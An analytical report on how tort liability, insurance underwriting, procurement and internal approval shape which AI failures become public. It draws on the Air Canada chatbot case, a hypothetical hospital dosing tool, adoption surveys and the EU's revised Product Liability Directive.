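# How liability, insurance and procurement affect which AI failures are seen first

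## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Companies train a general-purpose AI model once and then sell it for many uses, some of which start years before others. Suppose an online shop uses such a model for the chatbot on its help page. The chatbot tells a customer that she has 90 days to return a coat when the shop allows 30. The shop refuses her a refund, and she posts the exchange online. Suppose a vendor also offers the same model to a hospital to suggest drug doses. The hospital's pharmacists want trials, its insurer wants to know who checks the output, and two years later a committee is still considering the proposal. The chatbot's error becomes public within weeks, but nobody knows how the dosing tool would fail because the hospital has never used it.

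The shop's half of this has a real counterpart in Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline lost the resulting case and had to honour the discount. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses the case as its example of an unreliable AI agent. People who read the public record will find this case and others like it. What can they conclude about the uses of AI that are still waiting to be deployed?

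In this report, the developer is the company that builds and trains the model. A deployer, such as the shop or the hospital, puts the system to use with customers, staff or the public. A high-stakes use, such as dosing, is one in which a single failure can cause death, serious injury, very large loss or irreversible harm.

### From capability to public record

A failure reaches the public record as an AI failure only at the end of a chain with six links.

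| Link | The shop's chatbot | The dosing tool | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability exists | The model can answer questions about returns | The same model can propose a dose | The developer's research and training |
| Someone approves a use | A manager agrees in a week | A committee defers | Company caution, liability, insurance underwriting, procurement requirements |
| The system fails | It misstates the return period | It might confuse two units | Tests and supervision, some of them conditions of approval |
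| Someone notices | The customer does, when the shop refuses | Staff may blame the illness | Checking, and how visible the harm is |
| Someone traces the failure to AI | The chat log is enough | Several people and systems touched the order | Logs, lawsuits, insurers' investigations |
| Someone discloses it | The customer posts it | The hospital, its lawyers and its insurer have a say | Liability, insurance, reporting rules |

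The rates at each link multiply. Suppose, for example, that people notice half of a system's failures, trace half of those to the AI and disclose half of those they trace. The public then hears of one failure in eight. The disclosure rate is the share of noticed failures that become known outside the organisations involved, which here is a quarter. A use that nobody approves adds nothing to the record, however badly it would have gone. An empty record for hospital dosing could therefore mean that the tool is safe or that no hospital has switched it on.

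A filter is a decision or rule that stops, delays or narrows a use before it starts. All four filters act at the second link. Managers hold back a use that might embarrass the company, and lawyers advise against one that could bring a lawsuit. Insurers refuse to cover a use or cover it only on certain conditions. Buyers set requirements that a supplier must meet before the sale. Narrowing a use matters as much as stopping it. If the hospital allows the tool only for adults and has a pharmacist confirm every dose, the record will include only failures that occur under those conditions.

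Liability and insurance also affect what is disclosed after a failure. The prospect of paying damages gives a company reason to test a system before release or stay out of the market, but after a failure it also gives the company reason to say little. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the vast majority of viable claims settle before judgment, and that a victim may never learn AI was involved, as when a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login.

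An insurer's work divides in the same way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists tools that include pricing each customer's risk, monitoring behaviour, attaching conditions and refusing cover. After a loss, the insurer investigates the claim and can refuse to pay if the policyholder broke the terms. The investigation may well uncover the cause, but the insurer is the one who learns it. Trout also cites critics who have found insurers encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by hiding information. Trout works for an AI underwriting company and favours a larger role for insurers, so this concession carries some weight.

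Company caution and procurement have most of their effect before a failure occurs, but a purchase contract can also require the supplier to report failures afterwards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that White House memoranda of 2024 required government contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies.

### Liability: what an injured person has to prove

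Tort law lets people sue for compensation when someone else harms them, even if the two never had a contract. To win a negligence claim, a patient who received ten times the right dose has to show that the hospital or the developer failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping tests that others in the industry run. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

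Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took due care. One form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area, and American courts are reluctant to add others.

Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes product liability as a mixture of tort and contract law. A claim depends on whether the product was defective. The Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, recognises defects in manufacture, design and instructions. As the online textbook Open Casebook stresses, the patient would still have to prove causation and damages, and a product that works exactly as it should can injure someone without being defective. In practice, product liability is strict in some respects and close to negligence in others, and the mix varies by state.

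The law is partly unsettled on which of these doctrines apply to AI developers. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly does, since no American state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Negligence law protects people against bodily injury and property damage, but it covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The overdosed patient can therefore sue the developer if someone there was careless, while the customer with the misquoted refund generally cannot. Ramakrishnan doubts that contract or agency law would hold the shop to its chatbot's mistaken offer either, although Air Canada did lose its case. A developer choosing where to sell first thus faces far less tort risk from shops than from hospitals.

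Damages deter only a defendant who could pay them. A company is judgment-proof when a court could award more than its assets are worth. Once damages exceed those assets, a worse disaster does not increase what the company pays. Trout observes that for a company with large assets, the problem arises only with catastrophes.

### Insurance: what a policy does

An insurance policy moves part of a possible loss from the policyholder to the insurer. The policyholder pays a premium, the price of the cover, usually stated per year. The insurer pays for losses up to the policy limit, and the policyholder bears anything above it. In underwriting, the insurer decides which risks to accept, at what price and on what terms. An exclusion is wording that removes a kind of loss from the cover. A hospital whose policy excludes AI losses would pay for an AI system's dosing error out of its own funds, which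 gives it a good reason not to use AI for dosing.

Many existing policies neither explicitly include nor explicitly exclude AI losses. If such a policy does cover them, insurers call this silent coverage, and a shop may not find out whether it has any until it makes a claim. With affirmative coverage, the policy states that the insurer will pay for AI losses.

Both kinds of cover create moral hazard, meaning that policyholders have less incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers counter it with deductibles, which leave the first part of each loss with the policyholder, and with the monitoring and conditions already described. They also worry about accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces many claims at once. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect at one of them could affect thousands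 of policyholders together, including customers that look unrelated to an underwriter, such as a shop and a hospital.

### Incidents, near misses and warning shots

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The misquoted refund qualifies if the customer lost money, because *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, counts financial harm as harm to property. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not, such as a tenfold dose that a pharmacist catches.

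Perset and Aranda classify near misses as "hazards", while Wei and Heim count them as incidents and found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Two databases can therefore have different totals for the same year even if both counted correctly. Wei and Heim use "hazard" for a condition of the system itself, such as a model's tendency to confuse milligrams with micrograms. The hazard becomes a "situation" once the hospital connects the model to real orders, and it can then lead to a near miss or to harm.

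The line between harm and near miss has legal consequences. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law for developers of the most advanced models, mostly require harm before a company has to report. Under SB 53, even the unauthorised copying of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. International health rules are stricter, and a single case of smallpox triggers a duty to notify. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges organisations that use AI to collect near misses too, as data about the health of the whole deployed system. The dose that the pharmacist caught provides evidence about the dosing tool without harm to a patient, but in most cases neither law would require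 anyone to report it.

A warning shot is a limited failure that reveals a danger early and clearly enough for people to act before a larger failure. It can be an incident or a near miss. EA Forum's *Warning shot* uses the phrase more narrowly, for a global catastrophe that raises concern about later catastrophes, and calls lesser events "warning signs". That threshold is far too high for failures at refund desks and in hospital wards.

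Gwern's essay *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* criticizes the idea of a warning shot, arguing that calling an event one is a conclusion rather than an observation. Since nothing terrible happened, people can disagree about whether the event revealed a danger or just a minor bug that somebody has already patched. People who ask for a warning shot before they worry are asking for an event that will convince them, which is circular. Near misses can even reassure people, because each one ended well.

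The objection is strong against any definition of a warning shot that depends on whether people were persuaded. It is weaker against one that depends on whether the danger was visible, because a failure can then count as a warning shot even if people miss it. But someone still has to show that the fault behind the small failure could also produce the large one. An invented refund policy, for example, does not settle whether the same fault could produce a wrong drug dose.

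### Two expectations

On one view, early failures are small and instructive because cautious deployers start with tasks where mistakes do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that adoption in highly consequential tasks is slow, largely for safety reasons. The delay gives developers time to learn. For example, by the time a hospital starts using a dosing tool, developers have seen thousands of refund errors and fixed their causes.

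The opposing view is that caution removes or hides small failures, so large ones come without warning. A company that fears lawsuits has reason to eliminate embarrassing errors even if it doesn't fix the underlying fault. Ramakrishnan warns that it also has less reason to investigate and disclose new risks. Trout argues that customers punish the everyday mistakes they can see, but market pressure does much less to deter rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. On this view, the improving record reassures the hospital, and the first dosing failure anyone hears about is fatal.

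The broad trend fits both. Trout and colleagues observe that the worst incidents have gone from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. Small failures did come first, but that does not show that the refund errors taught anyone about the later dangers. Use of AI also grew fast over the same years, which would by itself bring more serious cases.

Better evidence would start with the causes of serious failures. Repeatedly tracing them to faults that had already appeared in low-stakes uses would support the first expectation, while finding faults that appear only under high-stakes conditions would support the second. Changes in the rules offer another test. If public reports fall after a court ruling raises developers' liability, confidential counts, such as those in insurers' claims files, can help explain why. If those counts also fall while use holds steady, systems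 have probably become safer. If they stay level, companies are disclosing less publicly. Internal files from before a large failure would also show whether there had been near misses that no outsider heard about.

To judge what an empty or reassuring record means for a given use, one can proceed in this order:

1. Establish which uses companies approved first, and whether this one has started at all.
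2. Work out who would pay for a failure.
3. Check what insurers cover, exclude and ask for.
4. Check what buyers demand before they purchase.
5. Trace whether a failure would become public, and through whom.
6. Compare the case with driverless cars and consumer chatbots, which reached the public by very different routes.
7. Correct the incident count for uses that never started and failures that nobody disclosed.
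8. Judge whether the small failures that remain warn of a large one.
9. Choose rules that would bring the missing failures out earlier.

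## Establish which uses companies approve first

A company rarely approves a use of AI in a single decision. Suppose the hospital's chief pharmacist asks for the dosing tool. A lawyer wants to know who would pay for a wrong dose and whether the vendor's contract would make the hospital pay. The security team asks where patient records would go and which other systems the tool could change, and it may want proof that the vendor meets a recognised standard. A compliance officer checks the proposal against privacy law and medical device rules. Any of these reviewers can send the request back or approve a more limited version, such as one that cannot enter orders.

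A pilot on one ward comes next. At first the tool suggests doses that nobody acts on, and staff compare them with the doses that pharmacists chose. If the results are good, pharmacists begin to see the suggestions, but a pharmacist has to approve every dose. Months later a committee considers using the tool on other wards, and the committee may eventually let routine orders through without individual approval.

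Many companies are less thorough. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents, AI systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages.

Executives' worries roughly match the reviewers' questions. The consulting firm BCG (2026) asked 2,360 executives for their top three concerns about AI. Privacy and cybersecurity came first at 53%, followed by a lack of control or understanding of AI decisions (41%), regulation (39%) and technological failure (38%). Of these, only concern about technological failure had risen since 2025.

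Some uses pass a company's legal and compliance review far more easily than others. A programmer who asks a model for code can test it, show it to a colleague and restore the old version if something breaks. The lawyer sees no customer who might sue, and the compliance officer can name the employee who checks the output. Pharmacists can also check the output of a dosing tool, but nobody can take back a dose once the patient has received it.

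These differences also affect which failures outsiders see. Bad code that a colleague catches and a misquoted refund may both cost the company little, but only the refund error reaches a customer. Early public failures should therefore come mostly from customer-facing uses where mistakes cost little, even if companies use AI much more for internal work.

### Why a manager may refuse what the owners would accept

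Suppose shareholders own the hospital and the dosing tool would save it $1 million a year, but each year the tool has a 5% chance of a failure that costs the hospital $5 million. The expected loss is $250,000 a year, so the owners gain $750,000 a year on average, and those with other investments can absorb a bad year.

The manager who has to sign has different incentives from the company. She gets a $10,000 bonus if the tool works and loses a job worth $300,000 to her if it fails. Her expected gain from approving is $9,500 and her expected loss is $15,000, so she refuses. If the owners also docked her $20,000 for the missed saving when she refused, refusing would cost her more than the $5,500 she expects to lose on balance by approving, and she would sign.

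Her caution is excessive only from the owners' point of view. If a failure would also do $20 million of harm to patients, and the hospital would pay for none of it, the total expected harm is $1.25 million a year. That is more than the tool saves, so she is right to refuse it, although her reason has nothing to do with patients.

BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) gives some evidence of such a gap between managers and owners. In its March 2026 survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members, about 60% of the chief executives agreed that their board was rushing AI. Boards represent owners, so the argument about incentives predicts this result. Board members' limited knowledge of AI could also explain it, since those less confident in their knowledge were more likely to think their company was moving too slowly.

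Delay is also risky for chief executives. In the earlier BCG survey, half of them believed that their job stability depended on getting AI right. The argument fits a compliance officer better, because she answers for breaches and gets little credit for a successful launch. If executives push for AI and people below them can veto it, a company would probably approve safe uses quickly and delay dangerous ones.

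### The 60% who slowed down

Trout and colleagues write that some 60% of business leaders admit to having "intentionally slowed implementation" over possible errors and malfunctions. "Business leaders" is too broad, because their source, *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (Apotheker, 2026), attributes the figure to chief executives. Apotheker, a BCG partner, wrote the article for the World Economic Forum. BCG's survey, published in January 2026, included 640 chief executives among its 2,360 respondents. It covered 16 markets and mostly companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it provides little evidence about small firms.

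BCG's published slides do not include the question, so it is unclear how long the delays lasted and which projects they affected. Only 6% of the companies planned to cut their AI investment if it failed to pay off within a year, so slowing down did not mean giving up. BCG put about 70% of the chief executives in a group that invests only where it sees evident value and low risk. Such executives can spend heavily on AI and still postpone every use that resembles the dosing tool.

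An older survey of more than 1,000 executives had similar results. CIO Dive reported that nearly three-quarters of their companies had temporarily paused at least one AI project over risk in the previous year. Both surveys rely on executives' own accounts, and some executives may describe a project that went badly as one they handled carefully.

### What companies were using AI for in 2026

Estimates of how many companies use AI differ widely because researchers count different things. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, based on a representative survey of American businesses, most of which are small. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two higher estimates. Ramp, a payments company, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September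 2026. In a McKinsey survey that leaned towards large organisations, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use.

These numbers don't measure how much companies use AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A firm that uses AI only lightly has few chances to produce a failure, even if it counts as an AI user in a survey.

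*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the bureau's October figures, in which 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Large firms are the ones with legal and compliance departments, so they should be behind if internal review mainly stopped AI. Review seems more likely to steer them towards some uses and away from others.

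Data on functions and tasks support that reading. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, reports that among firms that had adopted AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in IT. They used generative AI most often for writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Two-thirds of users relied on AI only to assist with tasks, not to take them over.

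In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was highest in data analysis, interpretation and writing, and lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual activity or direct contact with people or equipment. They suggest that responsibility or liability may limit use where the work involves care or safety. But a language model cannot do physical work such as lifting a patient or laying bricks, so much of the gap would exist even without concerns about liability.

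*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, comes closest to measuring stakes directly. Anthropic sampled about a million tool calls, which are single actions by agents that its customers had built. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible.

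These figures fit the pattern that internal review would produce, but they cover only one company's customers and rely on a model's classifications. Coding agents also make many small calls, which inflates their share. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Approving each step gets harder as the number of steps grows, so the safeguard that persuades a company to allow a use may be weakest on the most complex tasks.

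### Coding and customer service against medicine, credit and infrastructure

| Use | Who can catch an error first | What the company can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated tests, then other programmers | Restore the previous version |
| Customer service | The customer | Apologise and pay a small sum |
| Medicine | A clinician, unless the error looks like the illness | Little, once the patient is hurt |
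| Credit | An auditor who compares many decisions | Reopen the cases it can find |
| Infrastructure | Control-room staff, perhaps with seconds to act | Restore service, but not what people lost |

AI adoption has gone furthest in software engineering, where Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) call it "exceptionally rapid" in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. Customer service is a small share of Anthropic's sample, but agents that sort customers' requests are among the more autonomous.

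Whether medicine seems slow or fast to adopt AI depends on what one counts. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's page on the Census data, shows use among health care and social assistance businesses rising from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026. The figure for all businesses rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. In these figures, a clinic that uses AI to write appointment letters counts the same as one that uses it to choose doses.

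Hospitals also use AI on patients while keeping doctors in charge. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and had increased its number of radiologists by 55% in about nine years.

Finance is near the top of every sector ranking of AI use, but a bank can use AI to summarise reports for years without letting it decide who gets a loan. AI use in infrastructure is the hardest to assess. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* places transport and construction among the sectors that lag nationally, but energy companies and utilities told BCG they would spend 1.9% of revenue on AI in 2026, up from 0.6% in 2025. Neither source separates AI used in control rooms from AI used in billing.

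Coding is also riskier than its early approval suggests. A reviewer who approves an AI coding assistant is approving it for writing code in general, and that code may end up in a hospital's ordering system or a utility's control software. The company can restore the old version, but only after someone notices the fault.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the fullest case that organizations adopt AI later for dangerous uses. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and deciding to use those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden improvement in models need not suddenly change hospitals. Where errors can do serious harm, developers cannot learn quickly by trial and error. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of road testing could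 be only a little larger than the last.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence from about 50 applications that predict what individuals will do and help decide how to treat them, such as tools that predict criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most used simple, decades-old statistical models, and none used the methods behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason, because it is hard to anticipate every condition in which a complex model will have to work.

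Their example is a tool that the hospital software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In old records, a prescription showed that somebody had already spotted the disease, but on a ward the tool was supposed to warn doctors before they had spotted it, when there was no such prescription yet.

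The example gives a reason for hospitals to be slow to approve such tools, but it is weaker evidence that they are slow, because hospitals were already using this one. A review that relies on the vendor's validation can approve a high-stakes use early and by mistake.

As of 2026, the claim about the order of adoption stands on balance, although "decades" now looks too slow as a general forecast for work that people can check and undo. The claim concerns tasks where errors do serious harm, so fast adoption in coding does not contradict it. Rising adoption in health care would contradict it if clinical decisions accounted for much of the increase, but the Census figures cannot show whether they did. The low share of irreversible actions in Anthropic's data supports the claim.

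*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. The hospital's empty dosing record may likewise reflect the hospital's choices rather than the AI's abilities.

The argument also applies only to organisations that go through the process. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Failures involving criminals can therefore reach high-stakes settings long before approved uses do.

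### Staff who don't ask

Employees can also skip the review. If the hospital has no approved dosing tool, a tired doctor can still save ten minutes by typing a patient's weight and kidney results into a chatbot on her phone, though the hospital bears most of the risk.

The Census working paper gives a rough minimum for the share of firms whose workers use AI that the firm has not formally adopted. AI was part of a business function in 18% of firms, while workers used it for tasks in 23%, so the share is at least 5%. The difference is a minimum because some firms used AI in a business function but not for worker tasks. Weighted by employment, the two figures are 32% and 41%, which makes the minimum 9%.

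Some of this use breaks no rule, because many small firms don't have one. But the true figure is probably higher, because businesses can report only the use they know about, and employees who expect a reprimand have reason not to mention it.

This kind of use makes an empty record harder to interpret. The hospital could truthfully say it has never deployed AI for dosing, even though its doctors consult chatbots every day. If a doctor prescribes the wrong dose after consulting one, the hospital has no log of the exchange, and its investigators may never ask whether the doctor used a chatbot.

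### Developers that use their own models first

AI developers can use a model internally before any customer, insurer or buyer has examined it. Their own engineers are the first users, and most of the work is code that colleagues can check, so this use would easily pass an ordinary internal review. Yet the model may be stronger than anything on the market, and what it helps to build may later reach millions of people.

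Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, doubled its success rate on its staff's hardest tasks between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Outside users also let the agent run without approving each action more often as they gained experience, from about 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among the most experienced. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often.

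Customers could buy Claude Code throughout this period, so the figures are only indirect evidence about unreleased models. But they do show how quickly supervision can change inside a company when no outside party sets the terms. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code by 2026.

A stronger case came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Trout and colleagues describe it as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. Anthropic could announce this ability only because people had already run the model and seen it. If something had gone wrong in the weeks before the announcement, the public would have depended on the company to disclose it.

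How much this matters depends on where AI progress happens. *Lab vs. Life* compares *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which developers need feedback from real use to make progress. That need gives outsiders a chance to see failures along the way. In *AI 2027*, the most instructive failures happen inside one company.

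Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that risks arise mainly when organisations deploy AI, rather than when they develop it. The distinction is less clear when a developer uses its own agents to build its next product. For the purposes of the record, that use is a deployment, and nobody outside the company had to approve it.

### What to ask for

Anyone drawing conclusions from a company's clean record should ask for a list of the uses it approved, refused and postponed, with the date of each decision. The list should include the conditions attached to each approval and, for each refusal or postponement, the stage at which the proposal stopped and the reason.

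The reason for a refusal matters most. Suppose two hospitals turned down the dosing tool. The first hospital's insurer would not cover the tool, so its refusal is not evidence of how well the tool works. The second stopped after a silent pilot in which the tool confused milligrams with micrograms four times. The second hospital has found a serious fault without harming anyone, but other hospitals considering the tool may not hear of it unless someone asks for the list.

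Companies should also report AI use that avoided the review. A deployer should say what it knows about unapproved use by its staff and how it checked. A developer should say which unreleased models its employees use, what they use them for, and what has gone wrong.

Companies will hesitate to hand over such a list because a plaintiff's lawyer could use it against them. Anonymous surveys could recover part of the information. The British government interviewed 3,503 businesses for *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), covering barriers to adoption and human oversight, among other topics. Researchers could use a survey of that size to ask each business which use of AI it most recently turned down, and why.

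## Work out who would pay for a failure

To find out who would pay for a wrong dose, the hospital's lawyer can start by working out whom the patient could sue and for what. She can then check which contracts let the defendant pass the cost to another company.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days, but the same reply linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

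*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, explains why the deployer had to pay. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

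Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but that defence failed because the airline never produced them. A company that produces its terms at the hearing might do better. The decision also does not bind other courts.

The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It had earlier offered Moffatt a $200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept. If Moffatt had accepted it, the public would probably never have heard of the case, or of the email in which an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

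The decision does not mention who built the chatbot, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been an older, scripted one. A hospital therefore cannot tell from this well-known refund error whether the model behind its dosing tool has the same fault.

### How much of the loss reaches the developer

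Suppose a patient wins $5 million from a hospital over a dose ten times too high. The hospital bought the AI tool from a vendor, which built it on a developer's model. Three kinds of contract term determine how much the hospital can recover.

A disclaimer limits what the vendor promises. The vendor may state that it does not guarantee the tool's suggestions and that a pharmacist must check each one. A liability cap sets the most that one party can owe the other, often the fees paid over the previous year. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. The vendor might indemnify the hospital against copyright claims but not injury claims, and might require the hospital to indemnify it against claims from patients.

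The hospital recovers nothing if the disclaimer holds, and the caps still limit what it recovers if the disclaimer fails. With a cap of $400,000 in the hospital's contract with the vendor and $100,000 in the vendor's contract with the developer, the hospital bears $4.6 million of the $5 million loss, the vendor $300,000 and the developer $100,000. The developer, which is the only one of the three that can retrain the model, pays 2% of the loss.

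The patient signed neither contract, so the caps do not limit what she can claim from the developer directly. But if the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the developer can require the hospital to cover her claim. The public record of her lawsuit then names the developer, although the hospital pays.

Contract terms can also leave the customer with the loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. A customer who expects to lose the case has less reason to sue, so the agent's mistake may never appear in court records.

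To estimate who would pay, the lawyer therefore needs the contracts as well as the law, but contracts between companies are usually confidential. Outsiders can see that a deployer lost a case but seldom learn whether its supplier paid any of the cost.

### American claims against developers

Negligence remains the only clearly available route for the patient's direct claim in the United States, as Ramakrishnan concluded, but it is narrow. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil illustrates this with a car accident. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle.

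The overdosed patient would likewise have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, such as a standard test for unit errors, and prove that it would have prevented her injury. She probably could not win by arguing that the model was too poorly understood to be sold for dosing. A developer that runs all the usual tests has a good defence even if everyone in the industry knows the tests miss a lot.

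Weil wants much broader liability, so he has a reason to stress these gaps. But he writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that other legal scholars dispute only minor parts of his description of current law, and that his proposals are much more controversial.

The patient can rely on product liability law only if a court accepts that the model is a product. Families argue this in wrongful-death suits over chatbots, but the question is unsettled.

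### Europe's withdrawn directive and its revised one

The European Union considered two laws on liability for AI and kept one. The European Commission proposed the other, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. According to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts presume that an AI system caused the damage unless the defendant proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice to 6 October 2025.

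Some politicians want to revive the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act that October, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act is enough. As of December 2026, the EU has no general law on AI liability.

The law that survived is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It defines software as a product, which settles a question in Europe that American courts have left open. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

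The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected the date in May from "after 9 December" in the original text. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers disagreed about whether that directive covered software. Developers update their models often, so courts will probably have to decide when an old model has changed enough to count as a new product.

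Member states must also write the rules into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Of the other 24 states, twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the German parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, but that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. People generally cannot use a directive to bring claims against private companies until it is in national law, so for a time a patient in Munich may have rights that a patient in Vienna lacks.

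#### Who pays under the new rules

Under the European Union's directive, the patient would sue the tool's vendor as its manufacturer. She could also sue the developer if its model was a defective component of the tool. Each can be liable for the whole amount, and no contract term can limit what they owe her. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative instead.

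A hospital that only uses a tool is not a manufacturer, though an injured patient could still sue it under national negligence law. The hospital becomes a manufacturer if it sells the tool under its own name or builds a tool for its own use. Januschewsky advises software firms that internal use alone does not make them manufacturers. That is right for a firm that uses someone else's chatbot, but a hospital that writes its own dosing software should not rely on that advice.

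The companies can still divide the cost among themselves. The directive lets a manufacturer waive its right to recover from a small software supplier. The terms in the hospital example would therefore still matter in Europe, but only after the patient has been paid.

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence suits AI unusually well, because a developer could argue that no existing test would have revealed the behaviour. The defence is weaker if the developer keeps control of the model, which includes being able to supply updates, because the relevant period then extends beyond the release date. Countries can remove the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and that Germany will keep it for most products.

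#### What the patient can find out

Courts can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant shows that her claim is plausible. For the dosing tool, that could include test results, logs and earlier complaints. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the tool was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical difficulties make it excessively hard for her to prove. The vendor can rebut each presumption.

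These rules should change which failures people can trace to AI. Reed Smith expects the change to be greatest in countries where courts have had little power to order disclosure, and the Belgian government has acknowledged that the directive goes beyond Belgium's existing rules. But defendants have to disclose only evidence they have, which gives vendors some reason not to keep detailed logs.

Evidence disclosed to a patient may not become public, because judges can protect trade secrets and the parties can settle. The directive requires governments to publish final judgments from appeal courts and the highest courts, and the Commission will collect them in a public database. A case like Moffatt's, decided at the lowest level, would not be included. Since the rules cover only new products and appeals take years, the database will probably stay nearly empty for some time, even if AI systems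 are causing harm.

#### What falls outside

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the customer with the misquoted refund has no claim under it, nor does an applicant refused a loan because of a faulty credit model. Both depend on national law, which the withdrawn directive would have made easier to use.

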